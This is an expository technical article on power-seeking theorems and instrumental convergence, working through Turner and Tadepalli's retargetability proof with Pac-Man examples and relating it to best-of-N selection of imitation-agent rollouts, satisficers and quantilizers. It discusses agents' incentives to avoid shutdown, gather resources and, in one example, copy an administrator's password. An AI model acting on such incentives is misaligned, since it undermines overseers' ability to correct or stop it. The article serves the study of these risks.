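# Power-seeking theorems and the selection of rollouts from an imitation policy

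## Background: imitation, selection and keeping options open

Power-seeking theorems show that, in environments with the right structure, most objectives one could give a decision-maker favour actions that keep many later outcomes within reach. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) proved the first of these theorems in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, formalising an older worry that capable AI systems with very different goals would all tend to stay switched on and gather resources.

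The power-seeking theorems concern decision-makers that choose according to an objective. In many AI agents, however, a model trained largely by imitation generates several attempts at a task, and a separate procedure scores them and keeps one. Whether the theorems apply to such an agent depends on the model and the scoring procedure.

### An agent and its rollouts

Terminal-Bench is a set of command-line tasks for AI agents. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses one of these tasks as a case study. The agent receives a slow SQL query (a request to a database) and must write a faster one that returns the same results. The agent is a language model with access to a terminal. The terminal, the files and the database make up its environment. At each turn the agent takes an action, such as running a command, and the environment returns an observation, such as the command's output.

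The policy is the rule that turns the situation so far into the next action. A language model's policy is random. It gives each action $a$ in state $s$ a probability $\pi(a \mid s)$, so the same model can solve a task on one attempt and fail on the next. The word "state" has two meanings here. In the power-seeking theorems, it means the condition of the world. Bhandari, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents*, use it for the agent's history, which is its instructions plus every action and observation since, because the agent may see only part of the machine's actual condition.

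A rollout, also called a trajectory, is one complete run of the policy, with its actions, its observations and its result. Its probability is a product over turns:

$$P(\tau) = P(s_1)\prod_t \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\,P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t).$$

The policy supplies the first factor at each turn and the environment supplies the second. The outcome here is the submitted query and the state of the machine at the end of the run. Kwok and colleagues compare two rollouts of the same model on the SQL task, both of which produced a faster query. In one, the agent waited the full five minutes for the original query to finish on the real database and compared the two outputs directly. In the other, the agent built a fresh database instead of checking the new query against the real one, and this rollout failed.

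### Why an imitator's rollouts resemble its demonstrators'

An imitation policy is trained to act as its demonstrators would. The usual method, behaviour cloning, trains the policy to predict the demonstrator's recorded action in each state, without using any reward. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) analyses the common version, which picks the policy with the smallest total of $\log(1/\pi(a \mid s))$ over all recorded steps. A recorded action adds a large amount to this total if the policy gives it a low probability. Language models learn to predict the next token of text by the same rule, so a model that has had only this training is an imitation policy whose demonstrators are the people who wrote the text.

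The method matches single decisions, and it is not obvious that whole rollouts will match too. They do because logarithms turn the product above into a sum. The environment's factors are the same for every policy, so the policy with the smallest total loss is also the one that makes the complete recorded trajectories most probable. Foster and colleagues use this to bound the distance between the imitator's distribution over trajectories and the demonstrator's. With $n$ demonstrations and a finite set $\Pi$ of candidate policies that includes the demonstrator's own, they prove that with probability at least $1-\delta$

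$$D_H^2 \le \frac{2\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n},$$

where $D_H^2$, the squared Hellinger distance, is 0 for identical distributions and 2 for distributions that never overlap. Take a million candidate policies, ten thousand demonstrations and $\delta$ of one per cent. The bound comes to about 0.004. It follows that if the demonstrators never produce some kind of rollout, the imitator produces it in at most about 0.4% of runs.

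This strong guarantee depends on two demanding conditions. The candidate set must contain the demonstrator's policy, and the imitator must run in the environment where the demonstrations took place. Another long-standing concern is error amplification, in which a small early mistake takes the imitator into situations that no demonstration covers, where it imitates worse and makes further mistakes. Foster and colleagues show that the penalty for long tasks is milder than earlier analyses implied, at least for policies that use the same parameters at every step, as language models do. In their experiments with a simulated walker and an Atari game, the imitator's shortfall did not grow with the length of the episode, though their results on language generation were less clear-cut.

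The theorem also doesn't assume a good demonstrator, so a policy that imitates people who hoard passwords will hoard them too. In practice, the demonstrations may also have been filtered. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Editing World Model*, fine-tune an agent only on trajectories that passed verification, so it imitates the successes rather than the whole range of attempts. Most agents in use have also had further training on rewards, so "imitation policy" is an idealisation that fits some of them better than others.

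### Where selection enters

Selection can help because a model that fails a task on one attempt often succeeds on another. Kwok and colleagues pooled the rollouts from the whole Terminal-Bench leaderboard and found at least one success for 98.9% of the tasks. The usual rule for finding a successful rollout is best-of-N, which means sampling N candidates, scoring each and keeping the one with the highest score. The chooser is the procedure that scores and picks candidates, and its objective is the scores it assigns.

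Kwok and colleagues use a language model as the chooser. The model reads two rollouts alongside a list of criteria and grades each on a 20-level scale. The method then averages the possible grades, weighted by the probability the model gives each one, instead of taking the most likely grade. The averaging matters because a judge that returns a single grade ties on 27% of comparisons. On the same benchmark, this chooser reached 86.5%. With a poor chooser, the extra attempts may provide no benefit. In *SkillTV-Bench* (2026), the best verifier raised success by 22.6 percentage points, to 45.5%, when choosing among ten stored rollouts, while GPT-5.2 in the same role did slightly worse than a single rollout.

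Selection can happen at different places in a run, and the place determines what the chooser is able to change.

In whole-rollout selection, every candidate acts in its own copy of the environment before the chooser sees any of them. For the SQL task, that means N sandboxes with N databases. If one rollout wipes its database, the damage disappears with the copy, provided the rollout affected nothing outside it. Each candidate is an unmodified draw from the policy, because the chooser only decides which result to deliver and has no influence on what the agent did along the way. Bhandari and colleagues point out that copies are often unavailable, as when an agent works on somebody's own computer, which is then the only sandbox.

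Turn-level selection avoids the copies. At each turn the policy proposes N actions, the chooser picks one, and only that one runs. Its observation then enters the history from which the next N proposals come. Bhandari and colleagues write the result as a new policy,

$$\pi_N(a \mid s) = \mathbb{E}\big[\text{Select}(a \mid s, a_1,\dots,a_N)\big],$$

the chance that the chooser picks $a$, averaged over the lists of candidates that the original policy might propose. They prove that $\pi_N$ does at least as well as the original if the chosen actions are, on average over the states that $\pi_N$ visits, no worse than the original policy's own. On long terminal tasks, with four or eight candidates per turn, accuracy rose by 5–10%. The agents also behaved differently. They took fewer turns, spent less time looping over failed commands and tested their work more. For the imitation guarantee this is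 a real change, since a rollout assembled from selected turns is no longer a draw from the imitation policy, and after enough turns its history may look like nothing in the demonstrations.

Sun and colleagues run both arrangements as baselines, using the same verifier model. In one, the verifier chooses among three candidate actions at every turn, and in the other it chooses among up to three finished trajectories per task.

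A chooser can also rank candidate plans before any of them is carried out. A world model predicts how the environment would respond to each plan, and a scoring rule picks a plan based on those predictions. The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) calls this pattern propose–simulate–score. According to *R-WoM* (2025), it is useful for agents that operate a computer because many real actions are irreversible or hard to undo. *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026) describes a robotics example, GPC, which keeps a trained policy frozen and ranks the action sequences the policy proposes by their predicted results.

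Selecting among simulated plans requires an accurate simulator, because a plan can be selected when the simulator is wrong about it. In *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds* (2026), language models simulated the board game Diplomacy. When they lacked the other players' moves, plans looked more successful in the simulation than they proved to be in the real game engine. The robot planner in *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (2026) received one real observation and then relied on its own predictions. It succeeded in 23% of episodes when it looked five steps ahead and in 36% when it looked thirty steps ahead.

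### Instrumental convergence

The theorems formalise the idea that agents with very different final goals have reason to pursue some of the same intermediate ones. Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would show certain tendencies, including self-protection and the acquisition of resources, "unless explicitly counteracted". Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, condensed the argument into the example of a robot whose goal is to play good chess. The robot cannot play when it is switched off, so it should try to stay on.

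Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, named the idea the instrumental convergence thesis and gave it its standard form. According to the thesis, some intermediate goals would raise an agent's chances of success for a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Survival is the clearest example. An agent with a goal that extends into the future can usually do something to further it if the agent still exists then, so it has a reason to survive even if it places no value on its own existence. Bostrom disliked the word "drive" because it suggests a felt urge, whereas people can have good reason to do something without any such urge, such as filing a tax return, which helps with almost any plan they might have.

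The weak spot is the phrase "a wide range of final goals", because it leaves unclear how wide the range is and how to count goals. Until both are specified, a sceptic can reply that the whole idea projects human ambition onto machines.

### What Turner and colleagues proved

Turner and colleagues answer by counting reward functions. They use a finite Markov decision process, which has a finite set of states, a set of actions, and fixed probabilities for where each action leads. A reward function assigns a number to every state. An optimal policy collects the most reward over time, with later rewards discounted by a factor $\gamma$. They keep the environment fixed and vary the reward function.

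Suppose two actions are available, and the futures open after the first include a copy of those open after the second, meaning that swapping the labels of some states turns every future in the smaller set into one in the larger. The orbit of a reward function is the set of all versions of it that permute which state gets which reward. Turner and colleagues prove that, if the two actions are the only ways to reach the states behind them, at least as many members of any orbit favour the first action as favour the second. If the first action also adds a future that some reward function makes uniquely best, then in some orbits strictly more members favour the first. This is the sense in which "most" reward functions make it optimal to keep options open.

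A related result covers shutdown for agents that maximize long-run average reward. Turner and colleagues keep the rules of Pac-Man but replace the usual score with arbitrary rewards on the states. Running into the ghost leads to a single "game over" state, while the other directions lead to thousands of places where the game could settle. Avoiding the ghost is therefore optimal for most reward functions, and the same reasoning applies wherever shutdown is one terminal state among many alternatives.

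In the power-seeking theorems, "most" counts every permutation of a reward function equally. Designers do not choose reward functions at random, and Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good one.

The formal notion of power comes from the same picture. If power is the ability to achieve a range of goals, then the power of a state is how well an optimal agent would do from there, averaged over many reward functions:

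$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_R\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\big].$$

Here $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ is the highest total discounted reward the agent can get from $s$ under reward function $R$. The formula subtracts the reward for already being in $s$, which the agent can't control, and the fraction in front keeps the total from growing without limit as $\gamma$ approaches 1. If each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1, a terminal state has a POWER of 1/2, the average of one draw. A state from which the agent can stay put or move permanently to one other state has a POWER of 2/3, the average of the larger of two draws.

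This quantity is not money, influence or control over people. Money raises it only if money makes more outcomes reachable in the modelled environment, which need not contain any people. Turner and colleagues state that they do not yet formally understand when POWER-seeking policies would disempower others. Their measure also assumes perfect play, so anyone who could pick the winning lottery ticket counts as having the power to win the lottery.

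Even within the theory, the action most likely to be optimal doesn't always lead to the state with the highest POWER. In one small example environment, moving north leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4 and moving north-east leads to one with a POWER of 2/3, yet moving north-east is optimal with probability 2/3.

Keeping options open can be benign. By the same theorem, a robot crossing a room will tend not to smash a vase straight away, because breaking it rules out some future states. In the SQL task, the formal definition counts a rollout as option-preserving whether the agent backs up the original database before changing it or copies an administrator's password for later use.

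The result of Turner and colleagues covers optimal policies, whereas an imitation policy optimises no reward in its environment. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) extends the result to many decision procedures that are far from optimal. A chooser that ranks rollouts has an objective even if the policy that produced them does not. If the demonstrators rarely took more access than a job required, most sampled rollouts won't either, but the chooser can pick one that does if the batch contains it. The question is whether the chooser can bring back power-seeking when the policy only imitates.

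## The retargetability theorem, step by step

Turner and Tadepalli's theorem depends on one property, retargetability. A decision procedure is retargetable if the right change to its objective moves its choice from one set of outcomes to another. The procedure can be optimal, partly random or bad at achieving its objective. The proof is a counting argument, and a toy case with three outcomes illustrates almost all of it.

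### Six objectives for Pac-Man

Pac-Man stands at a fork. If he goes left, a ghost kills him at once. If he goes right, he survives and can then eat either a cherry or an apple. Suppose the game has no other endings, and let A = {ghost} and B = {cherry, apple}. Going right is the option-preserving move because Pac-Man can still reach either fruit, whereas death leaves him no further options.

Take an objective that gives the ghost 10, the cherry 5 and the apple 0. A maximizer, which always picks the ending with the highest number, goes left and dies. There are six ways to attach the same three numbers to the three endings:

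| Ghost | Cherry | Apple | The maximizer picks | Set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | ghost | A |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | ghost | A |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | cherry | B |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | cherry | B |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | apple | B |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | apple | B |

The maximizer picks the ghost under two of the six objectives and a fruit under the other four. Any three different numbers would give the same result, since the ghost gets the largest number in a third of the arrangements.

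We can read the answer off a table here because the table is short and a maximizer's choices are easy to predict. With ten endings, the table would need 3,628,800 rows, and working out a trained agent's choice in even one of them may be impractical. Turner and Tadepalli therefore get the same count another way, using only how the choice changes when the numbers change.

In the first row, the ghost has 10. Swapping the ghost's number with the cherry's gives (5, 10, 0), under which the maximizer picks the cherry. Swapping the ghost's number with the apple's instead gives (0, 5, 10), under which it picks the apple. The same two swaps turn the second row into (0, 10, 5) and (5, 0, 10). Each objective that favours death therefore leads to two that favour survival, and the four results are all different, so at least twice as many objectives favour survival as favour death.

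### Orbits, and what "most" means

For any chooser, let $p(X \mid \theta)$ be the probability that its outcome is in the set $X$ when its objective is $\theta$. The objective favours B if $p(B \mid \theta) > p(A \mid \theta)$ and favours A if the inequality is reversed.

The orbit of $\theta$, written $O(\theta)$, is the set of its permuted versions. The six rows of the table are the orbit of (10, 5, 0). An orbit is smaller when the objective repeats a number, because some permutations then change nothing. For example, the orbit of (10, 0, 0) has three members.

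Turner and Tadepalli write $p(B \mid \theta) \ge^n_{\text{most}} p(A \mid \theta)$ when, for every objective $\theta$,

$$\big|\{\theta' \in O(\theta) : p(B \mid \theta') > p(A \mid \theta')\}\big| \;\ge\; n\,\big|\{\theta' \in O(\theta) : p(B \mid \theta') < p(A \mid \theta')\}\big|.$$

The inequality means that every orbit contains at least $n$ times as many objectives that favour B as objectives that favour A. In the table's orbit, 4 objectives favour B and 2 favour A, so the inequality holds with $n = 2$. The earlier theorem about optimal policies had $n = 1$, so it guaranteed only that at least as many objectives favour B as favour A.

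The inequality counts objectives without weighting them by how strongly they favor A or B. An objective under which the chooser picks B 51% of the time and A 49% counts for B as much as one under which it always picks B. Objectives that make A and B equally likely count for neither.

### Retargetable choosers

A chooser is *simply retargetable* from A to B if a single permutation $\phi$ turns every objective that favours A into one that favours B. For the maximizer, swapping the ghost with the cherry is enough. A permutation never sends two different objectives to the same one, so each orbit has at least as many members that favour B as members that favour A. That gives $n = 1$, a weaker bound than the Pac-Man case allows, because the swap never reaches the two rows where the apple wins.

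A larger factor takes more permutations. A chooser is $n$-fold retargetable from A to B if, for each orbit, there are permutations $\phi_1, \dots, \phi_n$ that meet three conditions. For every objective $\theta^A$ in the orbit that favours A:

1. each permuted objective $\phi_i \cdot \theta^A$ favours B;
2. each $\phi_i \cdot \theta^A$ is an objective that the chooser could actually have;
3. different permutations never give the same result, even from different starting points, so that $\phi_i \cdot \theta^A \ne \phi_j \cdot \theta'$ whenever $i \ne j$ and $\theta'$ is any objective in the orbit that favours A.

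The condition on available objectives matters when designers rule some of them out. Suppose they only use objectives that give the apple 0. Only two of the six rows remain, (10, 5, 0) and (5, 10, 0). One favours A and the other favours B, so the factor drops from 2 to 1, even though Pac-Man's maze hasn't changed.

The permuted object doesn't have to be a utility function. One of Turner and Tadepalli's choosers takes a whole number from 1 to 6, picks the ghost if the number is 1 and otherwise picks a fruit. It is five-fold retargetable because 1 can be swapped with each of the other five numbers. A chooser that picks one of the three endings at random also qualifies. It gets a fruit two times in three whatever its objective, so no objective favours A and there are no cases in which the conditions could fail.

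### The proof

The theorem is that an $n$-fold retargetable chooser satisfies the "most" inequality with factor $n$.

Take any orbit. Let $O_A$ be the set of its members that favour A, and $O_B$ the set of those that favour B. Applying $\phi_i$ to everything in $O_A$ gives a new set, $\phi_i \cdot O_A$. Each of these $n$ new sets lies inside $O_B$, because the permuted objectives favour B and are available to the chooser. No two of the new sets overlap, because different permutations never give the same result. And each has exactly as many members as $O_A$, because a permutation can always be undone. Therefore

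$$|O_B| \;\ge\; \Big|\bigcup_{i=1}^{n} \phi_i \cdot O_A\Big| \;=\; \sum_{i=1}^{n} |\phi_i \cdot O_A| \;=\; n\,|O_A|.$$

The orbit was arbitrary, so the inequality holds for every orbit. The proof doesn't rely on maximization, rewards over time or a Markov decision process. The difficulty lies entirely in showing that a given chooser is retargetable in a given environment.

Different A-favouring objectives can share B-favouring partners, so giving each one $n$ different partners isn't enough. Turner and Tadepalli show this with an artificial decision function that uses the same three Pac-Man endings and the numbers 1, 2 and 3. It favours A under (1, 3, 2), (2, 1, 3) and (3, 2, 1), and favours B under the other three arrangements. Each objective that favours A still has two different partners that favour B. From (1, 3, 2), for example, the ghost–cherry swap leads to (3, 1, 2) and the ghost–apple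 swap leads to (2, 3, 1). But the ghost–apple swap also leads from (2, 1, 3) to (3, 1, 2). In total, the six swaps reach only three objectives, each twice, so the count is three against three instead of two to one.

### From a factor to a fraction

A factor of $n$ translates into a fraction of the orbit. Let $a$ be the number of members that favour A, $b$ the number that favour B and $t$ the number of ties. The theorem gives $b \ge na$. The share of the orbit in which B is at least as likely as A is then

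$$\frac{b+t}{a+b+t} \;=\; 1 - \frac{a}{a+b+t} \;\ge\; 1 - \frac{a}{(n+1)\,a} \;=\; \frac{n}{n+1},$$

and if $a$ is zero the share is simply 1. With $n = 2$ the bound is two thirds, which the table meets exactly.

The fraction counts ties in B's favour, because they are included in the numerator. Suppose two of the Pac-Man endings score 10 and the third scores 0, and the maximizer breaks ties by tossing a coin. The orbit has three members, one for each ending that can get the 0. If the apple or the cherry gets it, the ghost ties with the other fruit, and the coin decides between A and B. If the ghost gets it, the maximizer always chooses B. So B is at least as likely as A in all three cases but strictly more likely in only one. It would therefore be false to say that at least two thirds of objectives favour survival, but true to say that at most one third favour death. The second wording is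 safe for objectives with many equal scores, such as a test that every successful rollout passes.

### Where the swaps come from

Turner and Tadepalli use set copies to derive the permutations from the structure of the available options, because nobody will list the permutations by hand in a real environment.

Each option is a probability distribution over outcomes, so it can be a certainty, such as the cherry, or a gamble. Let $C$ be the set of all options, and let $A$ and $B$ be subsets of $C$. $B$ contains $n$ copies of $A$ if there are $n$ permutations of the outcomes, $\phi_1, \dots, \phi_n$, each of which only exchanges pairs, such that $\phi_i$ maps $A$ to a subset $B_i$ of $B$ and leaves every other copy $B_j$ unchanged. In Pac-Man, the ghost–cherry swap turns {ghost} into {cherry} and leaves {apple} unchanged, and the ghost–apple swap turns {ghost} into {apple} and leaves {cherry}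 unchanged, so $B$ contains two copies of $A$.

When A has several outcomes, each swap has to move all of them together. Suppose A has two certain outcomes and B has seven. B's outcomes form three pairs, each a copy of A, with one left over, so the theorem gives a factor of 3 and a fraction of at least three quarters. This bound is a little low, since a maximizer that scores all nine outcomes differently would pick from B in seven ninths of the orbit. Having more options is not enough, because B might consist of gambles that no swap can turn into A's certain outcomes.

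Each swap must also leave the full option set $C$ unchanged. Suppose a chooser chooses based only on the scores of its options, not their names. If someone relabels the outcomes and relabels the objective to match, the chooser makes the same choice under the new names. But relabelling the outcomes also relabels the option set, and unless the new set is the same as the old one, the comparison is between two different decisions.

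When the menu does stay the same, retargetability follows in one line. Suppose $u$ favours A. Then

$$p(A \mid \phi_i \cdot u) = p(B_i \mid u) \le p(B \mid u) < p(A \mid u) = p(B_i \mid \phi_i \cdot u) \le p(B \mid \phi_i \cdot u).$$

Both equalities follow from relabelling. The two $\leq$ signs hold because $B_i$ is part of B, and the strict inequality holds because we assumed that $u$ favours A. Comparing the two ends of the chain shows that the swapped objective favours B.

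The rule that a swap must leave the other copies unchanged prevents the collisions that made the three-against-three case fail. Suppose two objectives $u$ and $v$ both favour A, and different swaps send them to the same objective $w$, so that $\phi_i \cdot u = \phi_j \cdot v = w$. Under $w$, the probability of picking $B_j$ equals $p(A \mid v)$, because $\phi_j$ took $v$ to $w$ and A to $B_j$. It also equals $p(B_j \mid u)$, because $\phi_i$ took $u$ to $w$ and left $B_j$ unchanged. Since $u$ favours A, $p(B_j \mid u) < p(A \mid u)$, and so $p(A \mid v) < p(A \mid u)$. The same argument with $u$ and $v$ exchanged gives $p(A \mid u) < p(A \mid v)$, which is a contradiction.

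The requirement on $C$ is easily broken, for example by adding a tunnel to the Pac-Man maze that leads to the ghost or the cherry with equal chance. Swapping the ghost and the apple would turn this into a tunnel that leads to the apple or the cherry, which the maze doesn't have. The count still holds for a maximizer, because a fifty-fifty gamble never beats the better of its two results. For other choosers, the general proof no longer applies, and we have to check the case directly.

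In earlier work, Turner and colleagues had conjectured that if going right opens 500 times as many options as going left, then right is better for at least 500 times as many reward functions. Turner and Tadepalli proved a version of this for optimal policies that counts set copies instead of options. With a factor of 500, at most one objective in 501, or about 0.2% of each orbit, favours the smaller set. Their results also cover satisficers and best-of-N choosers that draw uniformly from the options.

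### The stubborn chooser

The theorem doesn't apply to every chooser. Turner and Tadepalli give the example of one that picks A whatever its objective is, so that $p(A \mid \theta) = 1$ for every $\theta$. In Pac-Man, it runs into the ghost under all six objectives. B still contains two copies of A, but no swap changes the chooser's decision, because that decision doesn't depend on the objective.

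*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) explains the theorem using one playing card in box A and two in box B. A sceptic called Bob asks why the number of cards should matter if the agent can decide on a whim to take the card in box A. Alice grants the point but thinks it is too broad. An agent that draws a card at random also ignores its objective, yet it still takes a card from box B two times in three. To avoid favouring box B, the agent must be strongly biased against it. Alice adds that interesting agents are not like this, since the reward function used to train a Pac-Man player affects how it plays.

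The theorem requires a chooser to respond strongly to its objective, and a little sensitivity is not enough. Suppose a maximizer adds a fixed bonus to the ghost's number before it compares the three endings. A bonus of 4 doesn't change the table. With a bonus of 6, the maximizer's choice in the rows (5, 10, 0) and (5, 0, 10) changes to the ghost, by 11 to 10, so four objectives now lead to death and two to survival. The theorem's conclusion is false for this chooser, even though it still responds to its objective by picking a fruit whenever the ghost has 0. With a bonus above 10, it picks the ghost under every objective. When a chooser ranks rollouts, a bias like this could come from the scores or from the policy that proposes the candidates.

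An algorithm can also fail to be retargetable because it explores too poorly. Turner and Tadepalli discuss Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player explores a temple and collects items. DQN, a reinforcement learning algorithm from 2015, explores too poorly to learn to leave the first room. They consider rewards that depend on the items the player holds at the end. No such reward gets a DQN agent out of the room, so changing the reward cannot retarget it to the rooms beyond. An algorithm such as Go-Explore, which searches the temple much more thoroughly, probably can be retargeted. They speculate that better algorithms will in general be more retargetable, since much of an algorithm's usefulness comes from people being able to apply it to different tasks.

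### What the theorem counts

The theorem concerns permutations of an objective, so its result depends on what the objective assigns numbers to. Consider a situation in Montezuma's Revenge where the player starts with five possible actions (up, down, left, right and jump) and going down is the only way to survive. If the objective assigns a reward to each first action, a maximizer is four-fold retargetable away from "down", so at least four fifths of every orbit favours some other action or ties. If the objective instead assigns rewards to the situations the player can end up in later, most objectives favour going down. Turner and Tadepalli consider retargetability over actions both less worrying and less useful than retargetability over final outcomes.

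The factor depends on this choice as well. If every possible screen after 1,000 steps gets its own reward, a maximizer leaves the first room under nearly every permutation, because far more screens lie outside the room than inside it. The factor is the number of outside screens divided by the number of inside ones, rounded down. But designers seldom write a separate reward for every screen. In a more realistic version that Turner analyses, the reward is a weighted count of the keys, swords, torches and amulets the player holds at the end, and the permutations only shuffle those four weights. The factor is then 3, so the guarantee falls from nearly every permutation to three quarters of them, although the game and the maximizer are the same.

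"Most" comparisons are also not transitive, although the notation suggests they are. Take three sets of outcomes, X, Y and Z, and an orbit of three objectives. From most to least likely to be chosen, the sets rank Y, Z, X under the first objective, Z, X, Y under the second, and X, Y, Z under the third. X is then more likely than Y under two of the three objectives, Y is more likely than Z under two, and Z is more likely than X under two. The same cycle can appear when three voters rank three candidates. So if most objectives favour keeping an administrator's password over deleting it, and most favour deleting it over never reading it, we still need a separate set of swaps to compare keeping it with never reading it.

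Finally, this theorem also counts every permutation equally and does not establish how likely each one is. In the SQL task, take a scoring rule that gives its top score to a fast query with the correct output. Its orbit includes rules that nobody would write on purpose, such as those that give the top score to a query that returns the wrong rows, or to a wiped database. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, makes a related objection to the earlier theorem. An agent acts on the values it has and not on permuted versions of them, so the count is little evidence of what a given agent will do. Turning the count into a probability requires a further assumption. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, openly assumes that, for agents whose goals are unknown, every assignment of utilities to outcomes is exactly as likely as each of its permutations.

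## Satisficers, best-of-N choosers and quantilizers

Several proposals for safer AI replace the maximizer with a chooser that optimizes less strongly. A satisficer accepts any option that scores well enough. A quantilizer picks at random from the top few per cent of options, and a best-of-N chooser considers only N options and picks the best. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), the intuition behind weaker optimization is that an agent needs more "optimization pressure" to discover a way of gaming its objective than to discover the behaviour its designers wanted. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New paper* (2015) announced the quantilizer and suggested that satisficing could also help with instrumental convergence by averting harmful instrumental goals.

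Turner and Tadepalli show that agents can tend to seek power even when they optimize less hard than a maximizer. Their Proposition A.11 establishes the "most" inequality for seven choosing rules, including satisficers, best-of-N choosers and quantilizers, with the same factor $n$ as for a maximizer. The proof requires the best-of-N chooser and the quantilizer to draw uniformly from the available options.

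### The definitions

An option is a list $c$ of probabilities, one for each outcome, and the objective $u$ is a list of scores for the same outcomes. The option's expected utility, $c^\top u$, is the sum of each probability times its score. If an option leads to the cherry with certainty, its expected utility is the cherry's score. As before, $C$ is the set of all available options. For each rule, Turner and Tadepalli define the probability that it chooses an option in a subset $X$ of $C$.

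A satisficer has a threshold $t$ and picks at random, with equal chances, among the options that reach it:

$$\text{Satisfice}_t(X, C \mid u) = \frac{|\{c \in X : c^\top u \ge t\}|}{|\{c \in C : c^\top u \ge t\}|}.$$

If no option reaches the threshold, the value is 0.

The best-of-$k$ chooser draws $k$ options uniformly from $C$, and the same option can come up more than once. It keeps the option with the highest expected utility and breaks ties at random. Its probability of choosing from $X$ is an average over all the batches it could draw:

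$$\text{best-of-}k(X, C \mid u) = \mathbb{E}_{a_1,\dots,a_k \sim \text{unif}(C)}\big[\text{share of the batch's top scorers that lie in } X\big].$$

A quantilizer has a fraction $q$ and a base distribution $P$ over the options. It ranks the options by expected utility and goes down the ranking until it has covered a share $q$ of the base distribution's probability. Then it draws from that top part in proportion to $P$:

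$$Q_{q,P}(X \mid C, u) = \sum_{x \in X} \frac{P(x)}{q}\, w(x).$$

The weight $w(x)$ is 1 for options above the cutoff and 0 for options below it. Options at the cutoff get the fraction that makes the total equal $q$. In Proposition A.11, the base distribution is uniform.

### Two properties that carry the proof

The proof uses only two facts about a chooser, and the argument from set copies already relied on both. The first is that nothing changes if someone swaps the labels of the outcomes and swaps their scores to match. In symbols, for each swap $\phi$,

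$$p(X, C \mid u) = p(\phi \cdot X, \phi \cdot C \mid \phi \cdot u).$$

The probability that a satisficer chooses an ending depends on the endings' scores, not on which ending has which label. For example, under the Pac-Man objective that gives the ghost 10, the cherry 5 and the apple 0, only the ghost and the cherry pass a threshold of 3, so the satisficer chooses the ghost with probability 1/2. If the ghost and the apple swap scores, the apple and the cherry pass instead, and the satisficer chooses the apple with probability 1/2.

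The second fact is that a set is at least as likely to contain the choice as any set inside it. If $X'$ is part of $X$, then $p(X' \mid u) \le p(X \mid u)$. This holds for any genuine probability, because a choice from the smaller set is also a choice from the larger one, as a chooser that picks the cherry has also picked a fruit.

Theorem A.13 turns these two facts into a general result. Suppose that B contains $n$ copies of A, through swaps that leave $C$ unchanged. Suppose also that the probability of choosing from a set depends only on the expected utilities of the options in that set and in $C$. Then

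$$p(B \mid u) \ge^n_{\text{most}} p(A \mid u).$$

Turner and Tadepalli call such rules EU-determined. The class includes a minimizer, which always picks the lowest score, and a chooser that only accepts options worth exactly 5. It also includes the Boltzmann-rational chooser, which picks each option with probability proportional to $e^{c^\top u/T}$, so a higher "temperature" $T$ makes it more random. If two such rules have both properties, so does a rule that tosses a coin to decide between them.

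Most of these results also cover the case where the designer is uncertain about the objective and can only give a probability distribution over objectives. The permutations then apply to the whole distribution, and the theorem compares average choice probabilities. Turner and Tadepalli prove this version for satisficers and best-of-$k$, but for quantilizers they prove only the version with a single known objective.

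### The rules on Pac-Man's three endings

The satisficer with threshold 3 favours B in two of the six permutations, ties in the other four and never favours A. The scores are 10, 5 and 0, so two endings always pass. In two permutations the ghost has the 0, so both passing endings are fruits and Pac-Man survives for certain. In the other four, the ghost and one fruit pass, and each gets a probability of 1/2.

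This meets the definition with $n = 2$, since two is at least twice zero. In the caption to their version of this example, Turner and Tadepalli describe two thirds of the permutations as strictly favouring B for every rule shown, but the correct figure for the satisficer is one third, as the entries above the caption confirm. The error doesn't affect the theorem, which doesn't guarantee that two thirds of the permutations strictly favour B.

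The count depends heavily on the threshold. At a threshold of 0, all three endings pass, and survival has a probability of 2/3 under every objective. At a threshold of 8, only the top ending passes, so the satisficer behaves like the maximizer and picks the ghost under two of the six objectives.

Best-of-2 has nine equally likely pairs of draws. If the ghost ranks first, the chooser picks it whenever it appears, which is in five pairs. If it ranks second, the chooser picks it in three pairs, one with the ghost twice and two that combine it with the last-ranked fruit. If it ranks last, the chooser picks it only when both draws are the ghost. The chances of death are therefore 5/9, 1/3 and 1/9. Two objectives favour A, though only by 5/9 to 4/9, and four favour B.

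A quantilizer with $q = 1/2$ and a uniform base samples from the top half of the base probability. The top-ranked ending holds a third of the base probability, and the second-ranked ending supplies the remaining sixth. Dividing by $q$ gives the first a probability of 2/3 and the second 1/3. With $q = 2/3$, the top two endings make up exactly the top two thirds, and the quantilizer makes the same choices as the satisficer with threshold 3.

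| Rule | Chance of the ghost when it scores 10 | When it scores 5 | When it scores 0 | Objectives favouring A | Ties | Objectives favouring B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximizer | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Minimizer | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Boltzmann, $T = 1$ | 0.993 | 0.007 | under 0.001 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Satisficer, $t = 3$ | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Best-of-2, uniform draws | 5/9 | 1/3 | 1/9 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
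| Quantilizer, $q = 1/2$, uniform base | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Quantilizer, $q = 2/3$, uniform base | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 2 |

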